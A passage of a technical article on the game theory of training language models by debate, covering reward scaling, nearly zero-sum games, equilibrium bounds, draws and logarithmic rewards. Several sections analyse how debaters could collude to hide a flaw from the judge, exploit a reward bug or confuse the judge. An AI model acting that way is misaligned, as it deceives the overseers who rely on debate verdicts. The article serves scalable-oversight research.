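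Let g_A be the gradient of Alice's chance of winning against the current Bob, counting only the effect of the weights on what Alice writes. Let g_B be the corresponding gradient for Bob. If Alice earns r and Bob earns β − αr, the average update is proportional to

g_A + α g_B.

Each role's reward changes only the probability of the text written in that role, so the two terms don't cancel merely because the rewards are opposed. The constant β drops out on average, but α scales Bob's term. Suppose a small change to the weights lowers the model's win probability as Alice by 0.05 and raises its win probability as Bob by 0.01. At α = 1 the net effect is −0.04, so training moves away from the change. At α = 10 it is +0.05, so training moves towards it. Training can still reach the same equilibrium at any α if the model can improve each role without affecting the other, but α affects where training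 settles if the shared weights force a tradeoff between the roles.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which a model's single response counts for both players of a zero-sum game, with reward r in one role and −r in the other, and the trainer normalises both rewards in one group. The two rewards push the probability of the same text in opposite directions by the same amount, so the strategic part of the update is zero. If the second reward were −αr instead, the same calculation would leave a signal proportional to 1 − α. The model would learn to favour the first player if α were below 1 and the second if it were above 1. Exact cancellation doesn't occur in an ordinary debate, because Alice and Bob write different texts.

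Normalising each role's rewards separately removes a fixed difference in scale. The standard deviation of 5 − 10r is ten times that of r, so dividing each role's rewards by their own standard deviation brings α back to 1. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) groups rewards by problem and role in this way, whether or not the roles share weights. Self-RedTeam, the self-play system of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, also normalises the attacker's and defender's rewards separately. Dividing both roles' rewards by a single standard deviation would leave α unchanged.

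Constants drop out of the average update, but they can still make training noisier. If Alice wins 63% of debates, subtracting a common average of 0.5 leaves her rewards about 0.13 too high on average and Bob's 0.13 too low. *Dr. MAS* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that such persistent offsets can increase the variance of the updates and destabilise training. Liu, Yu and colleagues instead subtract a separate running average for each game and role. Without it, their model stopped writing out its reasoning and its score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with it the score rose from 40% to 47%. The rewards were exactly zero-sum in both runs, so the collapse came from how the algorithm estimated its updates, not from any shared interest between the players.

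### Scales that differ by prompt

Many training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if Alice wins k of G debates on a prompt, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. In large groups, a prompt on which she wins with probability p gets weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), so prompts that one side usually wins count for more. The weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 3.3 at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1.

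Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't by itself upset the opposition between Alice and Bob. Bob wins G − k of the same debates, so his standard deviation equals hers on every prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with large groups the division makes a model maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Bob's version is 2 arcsin √(1 − p), and the two sum to π on every prompt, so the objectives still have a constant sum. But they are no longer linear in the players' probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply directly.

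The relative scale does vary by prompt if the trainer divides only one player's rewards, if the two players' groups come from different debates, or if both players train only on the responses that won. Davis and Recht show that this last method approximately maximises the logarithm of the win probability. If Alice wins on a prompt with probability p, that prompt gets weight 1/p for her and 1/(1 − p) for Bob. Bob's scale relative to Alice's is then p/(1 − p), which is 1 on a prompt where she wins half the time and 3 on one where she wins three quarters of the time.

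Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and Bob's scale is fixed at 1 on the first and 3 on the second. The players then change their behaviour so that Alice's win probability rises by 0.3 on the first prompt and falls by 0.2 on the second.

| | Change for Alice | Bob's scale | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | +0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Second prompt | −0.2 | 3 | +0.6 |
| Average | +0.05 | | +0.15 |

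Both players gain. Each prompt's game is strictly competitive, but the pooled game isn't.

This does no harm if each player can choose a strategy for each prompt separately. Bob's best reply on the second prompt is the same whether the trainer multiplies his reward there by 3 or by 1, and it doesn't depend on what he does on the first. So the equilibria of the pooled game are the pairs made of one equilibrium from each separate game, and Alice keeps her guarantee on each prompt. The players could both gain by trading concessions across prompts, but each would do better still by breaking the deal. Davis and Recht similarly point out that, for a single learner, maximizing any increasing function of the success probability leads to the same solution if the model is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum.

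The result changes if Bob has the capacity to learn to check only one of the two kinds of answer. Suppose checking would lower Alice's win probability by 0.3 on the first prompt or by 0.2 on the second. A critic strictly opposed to Alice would learn to check the first, but Bob learns to check the second, because that earns him 0.6 rather than 0.3. Compared with the strictly opposed critic, he leaves Alice 0.3 better off on the first prompt and 0.2 worse off on the second, as the table shows. Her average win probability is 0.05 higher than the lowest that a critic with Bob's capacity could force, so a trainer who treated it as the worst case would overestimate how well her answers stand up to criticism.

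It is uncertain how often real models face such trade-offs, and Davis and Recht say the practical effect of reweighting is hard to guess when there are several questions. Bay and Yearick measured how the weights shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run over 6,000 prompts, it also improved performance on the hardest prompts, where training without the division stalled. Weights can therefore matter even when the model has enough capacity, if training stops before the model has learned the best response to every prompt.

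## How the guarantees weaken when opposition is only approximate

If a trainer adds a small bonus or penalty to Bob's reward, the outcomes may fall slightly off the straight line that strict opposition requires. Each guarantee of the zero-sum model then holds up to an error proportional to the largest departure from the line. These errors concern only payoffs, and a bonus that hardly changes anyone's payoff can still change how often Alice gives a flawed answer.

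### Fitting the line

Write Bob's payoff matrix as

C = β − αA + E,

where A is Alice's payoff matrix, α is positive, and the residual E is whatever the line fails to explain. Let δ be the largest absolute entry of E. To find the line with the smallest δ, choose a trial value of α, compute C + αA at every outcome, and note the gap between the highest and lowest results. The best α makes this gap as small as possible. Then β is the midpoint of the gap and δ is half its width.

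In the lecture chapter's matrix game, a line with α = 1 passes through five of the six outcomes and misses the sixth by 1. Moving the line halfway towards the sixth outcome gives δ = 0.5. Tilting it to α = 1.2 reduces δ to 0.4, because C + αA then runs from 7.2 to 8, with its midpoint at β = 7.6. If no positive α gives a smaller δ than α = 0 does, the payoffs show no sign of opposition and the zero-sum model is a poor starting point.

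For large games, a linear program can find a nearby zero-sum game. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Pi, Heyman and Gupta, 2021) uses one to minimise the largest error. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) minimises the sum of squared errors instead. This is easier in networks of many players, but it can leave one large error among many small ones, and the bounds below depend on the largest error.

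The residual δ is in Bob's units. Alice's guarantees depend on its size in her units, which is δ/α. A trainer who cares mainly about those guarantees should choose the line that minimises δ/α, which isn't always the one that minimises δ.

### What an equilibrium still guarantees

Suppose the trainer ignores E, solves the zero-sum model and obtains an equilibrium (x, y). Alice's payoffs are the same in the model and in the real game, so she still can't gain by switching. If Bob switches from y to y′, he gains

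xᵀC(y′ − y) = −α xᵀA(y′ − y) + xᵀE(y′ − y).

The first term can't be positive, because y is Bob's best reply in the model. The second is the difference between two averages of entries of E, each between −δ and δ, so it is at most 2δ. The pair is therefore a 2δ-equilibrium of the real game, meaning neither player can gain more than 2δ by deviating alone.

Pi and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version, in which every action that a player uses with positive probability earns within 2δ of the best one. They divide the residual equally between the two players' payoffs, so with α = 1 each player can gain at most δ, whereas in the calculation above Bob can gain 2δ and Alice nothing. They tested their method on 10,000 random games at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 actions per player, and the actual error was below the theoretical bound in every case.

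The more important case is an equilibrium of the real game, because that is where training might end up. Let (x, y) now be any such equilibrium, let a be Alice's payoff in it, and let v be the value of the zero-sum game with matrix A. Against any strategy of Bob's, some reply earns Alice at least v, and she is playing a best reply, so a is at least v. Bob can't gain by switching to any other strategy y′, which means that

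αa ≤ α xᵀAy′ + xᵀE(y − y′) ≤ α xᵀAy′ + 2δ.

Alice's strategy therefore earns at least a − 2δ/α whatever Bob does. Since a is at least v, her strategy guarantees at least v − 2δ/α. No strategy of hers can guarantee more than v, so her equilibrium payoff a lies between v and v + 2δ/α. This is Rubinstein's argument for exact zero-sum games, except that Bob's inability to gain by deviating now limits Alice's possible loss to 2δ/α instead of ruling it out.

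The lecture chapter's game shows how loose the bound can be. With δ = 0.4 and α = 1.2, the bound implies that the row player's equilibrium strategy could guarantee up to 0.67 less than the value of 3.6, but its actual guarantee is only 0.1 below that value.

Interchangeability still holds in a weaker form. If Alice plays a strategy from one equilibrium and Bob plays a strategy from another, hers guarantees her at least v − 2δ/α and his limits her to at most v + 2δ/α. Games far from zero-sum have no such lower bound. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests…?*, point out that combining strategies from different equilibria can leave each player below their own security level.

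They also note that a player needs only her own payoffs to find a security strategy. Alice can therefore secure the full v whatever rewards the trainer gives Bob. She loses up to 2δ/α only because training against Bob leads her to an equilibrium strategy, which may differ from her security strategy.

### How much collusion can yield

Suppose Alice and Bob change their behaviour together, perhaps even acting on a shared random signal. Bob's expected payoff changes by −α times the change in Alice's, plus the change in the average of E. That last change is at most 2δ, so

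α × (Alice's gain) + (Bob's gain) ≤ 2δ.

If neither player loses, Bob can gain at most 2δ and Alice at most 2δ/α. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe games in which both players earn more by playing security strategies than they would in any equilibrium. They prove that such games aren't isolated exceptions, provided that one player has at least two actions and the other at least three. This can also happen in a nearly zero-sum game, but the combined improvement, weighted as above, can't exceed 2δ.

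The cap limits how much the players can gain, but not how much harm the verdict can do to someone who relies on it. Two debaters might hide a flaw even if they gain almost nothing by doing so.

### A small bonus and a large change in behaviour

Suppose the trainer gives Bob 0.05 more for bluffing and 0.05 less for checking, perhaps because checking takes more computation. The best line is still 1 − r, with α = 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.05. If Alice's answer is sound with probability p, Bob now expects 0.65 − 0.5p from checking and 0.35 + 0.1p from bluffing. The two are equal at p = 1/2, down from p = 2/3 before the change.

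| At equilibrium | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Alice's answers that are sound | 67% | 50% |
| Share of debates in which Bob checks | 17% | 17% |
| Alice's win rate | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Win rate that Alice's strategy guarantees | 0.633 | 0.55 |
| Share of debates won by a flawed answer | 21% | 32% |

The bonus doesn't change Alice's payoffs, so Bob still checks one time in six and her win rate stays the same. The share of debates won by flawed answers rises by half, but a trainer who monitored only Alice's win rate and the frequency of checks would not notice.

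Alice's guarantee falls because a critic who always checks would now limit her to 0.55. The bound allows a drop of 2δ = 0.1, to 0.533, so this bonus causes most of the permitted loss.

The size of the shift depends on how sharply the judge separates the outcomes. Bob's preference for checking over bluffing falls by 0.6 as Alice goes from always giving flawed answers to always giving sound ones, so a bonus that changes this preference by 0.1 shifts her share of sound answers by 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percentage points. If checks exposed fewer flaws, so that a flawed answer won 55% of checked debates rather than 30%, the same bonus would cut the share of sound answers from 43% to 14%.

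Balcan and Braverman study this sensitivity in general in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010). They call a game (ε, Δ)-stable if, after any change of up to ε in each payoff, every equilibrium of the new game is within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. Distance here is the amount of probability that has to move between actions. In the game above, changing only Bob's payoffs, by at most 0.05 each, can put Alice's share of sound answers anywhere between 1/2 and 5/6, so the bonus is the worst case for honesty.

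For constant-sum games, Balcan and Braverman relate stability to how quickly a strategy's guarantee worsens as the strategy moves away from optimal. A steep decline keeps approximate equilibria close to exact ones. In the running example, Alice's guarantee is 0.3 + 0.5p when p is below 2/3. When δ is 0.05, an equilibrium strategy must guarantee at least 0.533, so p can't fall below 0.467. A trainer who knows this slope can therefore use a bound on payoffs to bound behaviour. Above 2/3, the guarantee declines by only 0.1 per unit of p, so the same calculation gives no useful upper limit.

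### Learning in nearly zero-sum games

The bounds on equilibria are of little use for training unless training comes near an equilibrium. The fourth bound covers players who learn with low regret. A player's average regret is the extra payoff per round that the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play. Let a be Alice's average payoff, ρ_A and ρ_B Alice's and Bob's average regrets, and x̄ and ȳ their average strategies.

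1. Against ȳ, no strategy earns Alice more than a + ρ_A. Some strategy always earns her at least v, so a ≥ v − ρ_A.
2. For any fixed strategy y′, Bob's regret implies αa ≤ α x̄ᵀAy′ + 2δ + ρ_B. The 2δ arises as before, from the difference between two averages of E.
3. Alice's average strategy x̄ therefore secures at least v − ρ_A − (2δ + ρ_B)/α, and her average payoff is at most v + (2δ + ρ_B)/α.

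As the regrets shrink towards zero, the error approaches 2δ/α. With δ = 0 and α = 1, the average strategies form an approximate equilibrium with error ρ_A + ρ_B. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) states this standard result for zero-sum games. A trainer can reproduce x̄ exactly by saving the model every round and picking one saved version at random for each question.

Low regret guarantees less in arbitrary two-player games than in zero-sum ones. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game without assuming opposed payoffs. Players with low regret then approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. The bound above also applies to these distributions, so near-opposition still keeps Alice's payoff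 close to v even when the players' choices are correlated.

Reaching low regret takes many rounds when the actions are texts. Chen and colleagues give a method whose total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible texts. If each text is a string of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, and average regret falls to 0.05 only after about 280,000 rounds, ignoring the constant factor. The method also needs an oracle that can find the best reply to a noisy record of past play, and a language model can at best approximate one. When δ is small, imperfect learning may well cause more error than the departure from exact opposition.

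Players' average strategies can be close to equilibrium even if their current strategies never settle. In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain and colleagues study the current strategies. Their players use a smooth form of Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running score for every action and chooses high-scoring actions more often. An exploration rate τ sets how random this choice is, from almost always the best-scoring action at low τ to nearly uniform at high τ. In a zero-sum game with positive τ, the strategies converge to a unique equilibrium in which players still choose with some randomness.

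They measure how far a game is from a zero-sum one by the largest difference between the two games in what any player gains from any switch of strategy. This distance, d, is at most 2δ if no payoff differs by more than δ. They prove that with N players and a lowest exploration rate of τ, the strategies end within Nd/τ of the zero-sum game's noisy equilibrium. This gap is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions coincide. The theorem applies to games near exact zero-sum ones, and they leave games that become zero-sum only after rescaling to future work.

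High exploration makes behaviour robust because it makes players less responsive to all rewards. At τ = 0.75, the rate used in most of the experiments, the bluff bonus in the running example would lower Alice's share of sound answers only from 57.0% to 56.4%. At τ = 0.05, it would lower the share from 75% to 61%. But players at τ = 0.75 are also poor strategists. In general, a player with two actions can gain at most τ ln 2 by switching, which here is about 0.52, more than half the range of a win probability.

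The experiments agree with the theorem. In games with three players in a chain, learning settled near the zero-sum equilibrium, but further from it as the distance from a zero-sum game grew from 0.75 to 2. When Hussain and colleagues added fresh noise to the payoffs every 50 steps, the strategies kept moving but stayed in the same region. However, in one competitive game whose nearest zero-sum game was up to 7.2 away, the theorem ruled out no strategies at low exploration rates, because the region it gave covered all of them.

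Not all such instability comes from imperfect opposition. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) examines multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret algorithm that favours actions with high accumulated payoffs. With a fixed step size, the algorithm is chaotic even in exact zero-sum games, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. The paper splits each game into a zero-sum part and a common-interest part, and shows that the first contributes to chaos while the second works against it. A slight common interest therefore doesn't remove the chaos where the zero-sum part dominates.

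Other algorithms do settle, such as optimistic mirror descent, in which each player expects the next round to resemble the last. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) shows that in zero-sum games and some related classes, it reaches a strategy pair within ε of equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The proof requires that the players' regrets never add up to less than zero. In a nearly zero-sum game with α = 1, the sum can be as low as −2δ per round. The same argument then no longer rules out strategies that keep moving indefinitely, but it still limits their average movement, and the limit shrinks with δ.

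### Repeated play

A debate with several rounds is still a single play of one game, because a strategy is a complete plan for the whole exchange. Repetition matters when players remember earlier debates and can adjust their behaviour in response. An arrangement that a player would break in a single debate may then last, because each player can punish the other in later debates for breaking it.

With the bluff bonus in place, Alice expects 0.633 and Bob 0.4 at the equilibrium of a single debate. If Bob never checks and Alice gives sound answers in three debates out of five, she averages 0.64 and he averages 0.41, so both do slightly better. This arrangement would fail in a single debate, because Alice could gain 0.1 by giving a flawed answer when a sound one was due. In a long series, Bob could respond by returning to the one-debate equilibrium for good, which would lower her average by about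 0.007 per debate. That threat deters her only if she cares about roughly the next fifteen debates. Bob could gain 0.3 by unexpectedly checking a flawed answer, but he would lose 0.01 per debate afterwards, so he is deterred only if he cares about roughly the next thirty.

The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, generalizes this. If players are patient enough and there is no known final round, almost any average payoffs possible in the game can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the opponent could hold them to. If both know which debate is the last, the arrangement above fails. They have no reason to cooperate in the last debate, so a threat made in the one before has no effect, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

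Near-opposition limits how much repetition can change average payoffs. Alice can play her security strategy in every debate and average at least v. Bob can play his strategy from the zero-sum model and average at least β − αv − δ. The sum of Bob's average and α times Alice's can't exceed β + δ, so Alice's average still lies between v and v + 2δ/α, the same range as in a single debate. With δ = 0, repetition can't change either player's average payoff.

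The players' behaviour can vary more. Bob checks one debate in six at the one-debate equilibrium and none under the arrangement. The user happens to benefit in this example, because flawed answers win 28% of debates rather than 32%, but neither player's reward gives them a reason to aim for that. The players' combined gains also add up over repeated debates. At δ = 0.05 and α = 1, they can reach 0.1 per debate, equivalent to 100 wins over a thousand debates.

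### Why a small average residual proves little

All four bounds require δ to cover every outcome the players can reach, including outcomes that never occurred in training. A trainer who computes the residual on logged debates learns its size only for the outcomes in those logs.

Suppose a bug in the reward code gives both players a reward of 1 whenever Bob concedes to an answer that contains a certain phrase, and this has happened in one of 10,000 logged debates. The average residual from the line 1 − r is then 0.0001. But the concession gives each player the highest possible reward, so neither has any reason to change strategy if training reaches this outcome. It is an equilibrium in which Alice's win rate is 1 rather than 0.633.

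More data from the same models helps only a little. If 10,000 independent debates contain no residual above 0.05, the trainer can be 95% confident that such residuals occur in fewer than about 0.03% of debates between these models on these questions. But the next training step changes the models in whatever direction raises their rewards, which may make such residuals more common.

The reward code is often a better source for δ than the data. If Bob earns 1 − r plus three further terms, and the code limits each of those terms to between −0.01 and 0.01, then δ is at most 0.03 whatever the models write. This calculation doesn't work if a term has no limit, such as a penalty that grows with every extra word.

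A trainer can also estimate Alice's guarantee without δ by freezing Alice, training a new critic whose only reward is 1 − r, and recording how often Alice still wins. Her true guarantee can't be higher than her expected win rate against this critic, but it may be lower, because a stronger critic might find attacks that this one missed.

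## Draws, confidence scores and logarithmic rewards

If a debate can end only in a win for Alice or a win for Bob, and each prefers to win, any reward that depends only on the verdict keeps them strictly opposed. Allowing draws or basing rewards on the judge's confidence removes this guarantee.

### Two verdicts

Suppose Alice earns w_A for winning and l_A for losing, and Bob earns w_B and l_B. If Alice wins with probability P, their expected payoffs are

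- l_A + (w_A − l_A)P for Alice,
- w_B − (w_B − l_B)P for Bob.

Eliminating P shows that Bob's payoff equals β minus α times Alice's payoff, with α = (w_B − l_B)/(w_A − l_A) and β = w_B + αl_A. Since both players prefer to win, α is positive and the game is strictly competitive. The relation is linear because a graph of the two players' payoffs has only two points, and two points always lie on a line.

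The proof holds however P depends on what the debaters write, so the debaters are just as opposed under a gullible or biased judge as under a perfect one.

Kenton and colleagues poll their judge eight times per debate, so Alice's share of the votes can take nine values. The result still holds because her reward is her share of the votes, and her expected share is the probability that a single vote goes to her. If they instead gave a fixed reward for winning the majority, a four–four split would be a draw, which is a third verdict. With a judge equally likely to vote either way, 27% of debates would end in a draw.

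### A third verdict

Let a win pay 1 and a loss 0, and let a draw pay Alice d_A and Bob d_B. The two decisive verdicts fix a line on which the payoffs add to 1. If the debaters can bring about any of the three verdicts, the game is strictly competitive only if the draw lies on that line too:

d_A + d_B = 1.

If the two debaters' payoffs for a draw add to less than 1, both prefer some gamble on who wins to a certain draw. If those payoffs add to more than 1, both prefer a certain draw to some such gamble. The draw payoffs do no harm if the debaters can't affect how often draws occur, because they then add only a constant to each debater's expected payoff.

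Chess tournaments satisfy the condition because each player gets half a point for a draw, but football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw don't. Two football teams that meet twice earn two points each if they draw both matches, but three each if they win one match each.

The draw payoffs needn't be equal. A trainer could count every draw as a loss for Alice and a win for Bob, which would place the burden of proof on her and keep the game constant-sum.

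*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a research agenda that lets the judge leave a debate undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, which are chains of reasoning too long and complicated for an honest opponent to rebut concisely. Radhakrishnan left this option out of the experiments for simplicity. Asked about it, Radhakrishnan replied that abstention would make it harder for a dishonest debater to win, but would also make the honest debater's job harder.

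Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, asks for the same caution from a judge who reports a probability. The judge should stay at 50–50 even if one debater argued much better, unless that debater has made a fully satisfactory case. Many debates would go unresolved, which Bowman accepts as long as the resolved ones are right. Leaving debates unresolved is compatible with strict opposition. In Bowman's scheme, a judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that debater a small positive reward and the other a small negative one, so an undecided judge can give both zero.

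### Penalising inconclusive debates

A trainer might instead want to punish both debaters when the judge is confused, since a confusing debate is useless. This can lead a debater to keep quiet about a flaw in the opponent's answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of winning when Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he points it out, there is a 10% chance that he confuses the judge. If the judge understands him, his chance of winning rises to 55%.

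| | Bob stays silent | Bob points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Draw pays 1/2 each: Bob expects | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Draw pays 1/2 each: Alice expects | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| Both lose if the judge is confused: Bob expects | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Both lose if the judge is confused: Alice expects | 0.5 | 0.405 |

When a draw pays 1/2, Bob expects 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 from speaking, so he speaks. When confusion means both lose, he expects only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and stays silent. Alice also prefers his silence, so both debaters now gain from keeping the flaw from the judge.

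More generally, let c be the chance of confusion and g the rise in Bob's chance of winning if the judge follows him. If confusion leads to a draw worth 1/2, speaking raises his expected reward by (1 − c)g, which is positive for any c below 1. If confusion makes both debaters lose, speaking helps him only when g exceeds c/(2(1 − c)). The threshold is 0.056 when c is 10% and 0.21 when c is 30%, so the penalty most often deters debaters from pointing out the flaws that are hardest to explain.

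The penalty does discourage a losing debater from confusing the judge, though. Suppose Bob has a 20% chance of winning and can make a muddled argument that has a 10% chance of confusing the judge into declaring a draw and otherwise changes nothing. If a draw is worth 1/2, making the argument raises his expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.23. If a draw counts as a loss for both players, making it lowers his payoff to 0.18. No constant-sum rule can remove this incentive for both players, because the draw payoffs add to 1 and at least one player must receive 1/2 or more. A trainer therefore has to choose between giving a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge and giving both debaters a reason to avoid difficult points.

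The bounds for approximate opposition indicate how much harm the penalty could do. If the chance of confusion never exceeds 10%, whatever the debaters write, their payoffs sum to between 0.9 and 1. The residual δ is then at most 0.05, and Alice's equilibrium strategy guarantees her a payoff no more than 0.1 below the value. But if the debaters can find text that always confuses the judge, δ rises to 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 1, the whole range of her payoffs.

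### Rewards based on the judge's confidence

Many debate systems use the judge's stated probability p that Alice is right, which carries more information than a verdict. Suppose the debaters can bring about any p, and the trainer applies the same formula g to both sides, so that Alice earns g(p) and Bob earns g(1 − p). Their rewards then have the same range, so α must be 1. The game is strictly competitive exactly when g(p) + g(1 − p) is the same for every p and g isn't constant.

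| Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Sum at p = 0.5 | Sum at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 − p | 1 | 1 |
| ln(p/(1 − p)) | ln((1 − p)/p) | 0 | 0 |
| ln p | ln(1 − p) | −1.386 | −2.408 |
| p² | (1 − p)² | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The first two rows pass. The second uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Logarithmic rewards fail because their sum is highest when the judge is undecided, and squared rewards fail because their sum is highest when the judge is certain.

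A trainer can make any reward formula zero-sum by subtracting the opponent's reward from each player's own. Kovařík and Carey's simplest debate model has this form: a debater loses reward as the judge's final belief moves away from her answer, and gains reward as it moves away from her opponent's. With logarithmic rewards, subtracting ln(1 − p) from ln p gives the log-odds. The same subtraction turns a debate that both players lose into a draw, halfway between a win and a loss.

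Log-odds rewards are strictly opposed, but they define a different game from linear ones. Moving the judge from 90% to 99% adds 2.40 to a debater's reward, more than the 2.20 for moving from 50% to 90%. A debater who leaves the judge at 60% in each of ten debates earns 4.05 in total, while one who narrowly loses nine at 45% and reaches 99.99% in the tenth earns 7.40. Training on log-odds therefore gives a few extreme judgments a great deal of weight.

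### Why logarithmic rewards favour an undecided judge

With rewards ln p and ln(1 − p), Alice always wants the judge to be more confident in her answer and Bob always wants the reverse. They are therefore opposed on pure outcomes, but not once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a risky line of argument will leave the judge at either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Each debater's expected reward is

(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2 = −1.204.

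If both debaters avoid the argument and leave the judge at 0.5, each gets ln 0.5 = −0.693. Both prefer this to the gamble, although the judge's average confidence is 0.5 either way. Both would also prefer any guaranteed confidence between about 0.3 and 0.7 to the gamble.

The debaters share this interest only when they can't predict an argument's effect. If Alice knows that a quotation will bring the judge's confidence in her side to 0.9, she gains by using it, however much Bob loses. If neither can tell how the judge will take it, both would rather leave it out.

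The departure from strict opposition is small when the judge stays close to even odds. If p stays between 0.4 and 0.6, a line of slope −1 fits the rewards with δ = 0.02. If p ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, the same slope gives δ = 1.6, and δ grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1.

The running example shows how this can affect the answers. If each entry in the original table (0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7) is the judge's confidence in Alice instead of her chance of winning, the equilibria under the three kinds of reward are as follows.

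| Reward | Share of Alice's answers that are sound | Share of debates in which Bob checks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67% | 17% |
| Log-odds | 63% | 17% |
| Logarithmic | 55% | 14% |

As with the bluff bonus, Alice gives fewer sound answers, but the judge's mean confidence in her stays at about 0.63 or 0.64 in all three cases. Under logarithmic rewards, Alice's equilibrium payoff is −0.47, but her strategy guarantees only −0.66. To guarantee −0.47, she would have to give sound answers 75% of the time. Log-odds rewards also change her behaviour a little, but her guarantee still equals her equilibrium payoff because that game is zero-sum.

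*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used logarithmic rewards with human debaters. In each debate, two people who had read a short story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Each debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. The judge scored the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule gives the judge a reason to be honest, because reporting their true belief maximises their expected score, but it gives the debaters no such reason, because they aren't making forecasts.

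Most judges began close to 50%, where the debaters' scores add to −2. If the judge finishes at 90%, the total falls to −3.47, so the debaters' combined score is highest if the judge learns nothing and stays at 50%. There is no sign that this harmed the debates, since judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert. The judge also decided when to stop, which made it harder for debaters to stall. But Michael and colleagues didn't test a linear score, and they ranked honest and dishonest debaters on separate leaderboards, so a debater's rank depended on outscoring others in the same role rather than the opponent.

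### A parallel in generative adversarial networks

Researchers training generative adversarial networks made a similar change to the reward years earlier, for a practical reason. In these networks, a generator produces fake samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real. In the zero-sum version, the discriminator's reward on a fake is ln(1 − D) and the generator's is −ln(1 − D).

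Ian Goodfellow, who introduced these networks with colleagues in 2014, explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the zero-sum version is useful for theory but doesn't perform especially well. When the discriminator confidently rejects the fakes, the generator's gradient vanishes, so it learns little. The usual remedy is the non-saturating loss, which rewards the generator with ln D, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a fake being real. If D is 1%, the generator's reward rises with the log-odds of D at a rate of 0.01 in the zero-sum version and 0.99 in the non-saturating one.

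On fake samples, the rewards are now ln D and ln(1 − D). This is the same pair as in logarithmic debate, except that the discriminator is both opponent and judge. Goodfellow notes that the game is no longer zero-sum and that no single value function describes it. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the 2014 paper's theory covered the zero-sum game, but its published experiments used the non-saturating loss.

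The change can be harmless close to an equilibrium. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that the two versions are locally equivalent there in a toy network called the Dirac-GAN. The discriminator's output D is 1/2 at that equilibrium, and at that value both losses give the generator the same gradient. But the judge in a debate needn't settle at even odds. In the running example, the judge's confidence varies between 0.3 and 0.8 at equilibrium, and the logarithm changes the players' behaviour.

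### Rewards in published debate training

Most published work on training language models to debate has used strictly opposed rewards from the judge. Radhakrishnan trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2 on log-odds rewards, computed as the difference between the judge model's scores for the two answers. Each debater also received a separate rating from a preference model, a network trained to predict which texts people prefer. Because both debaters could raise their ratings at once, their total rewards were no longer strictly opposed. Later experiments without the preference model gave qualitatively similar results.

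Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared linear, log-odds and logarithmic rewards directly. Their debaters, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, argued over short stories that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. For two speeches that leave the judge with confidence C₀ and C₁ in the speaker's side, the linear version trains the model to prefer the first with probability

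σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and γ sets the strength of the preference. The other two versions replace each C with its logarithm or its log-odds. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better and discards the size of the difference.

| Win rate against | Logarithmic reward | Log-odds reward |
|---|---|---|
| The model before DPO | 79% | 76% |
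| Ordinary DPO | 67% | 71% |
| Linear reward | 41% | 42% |

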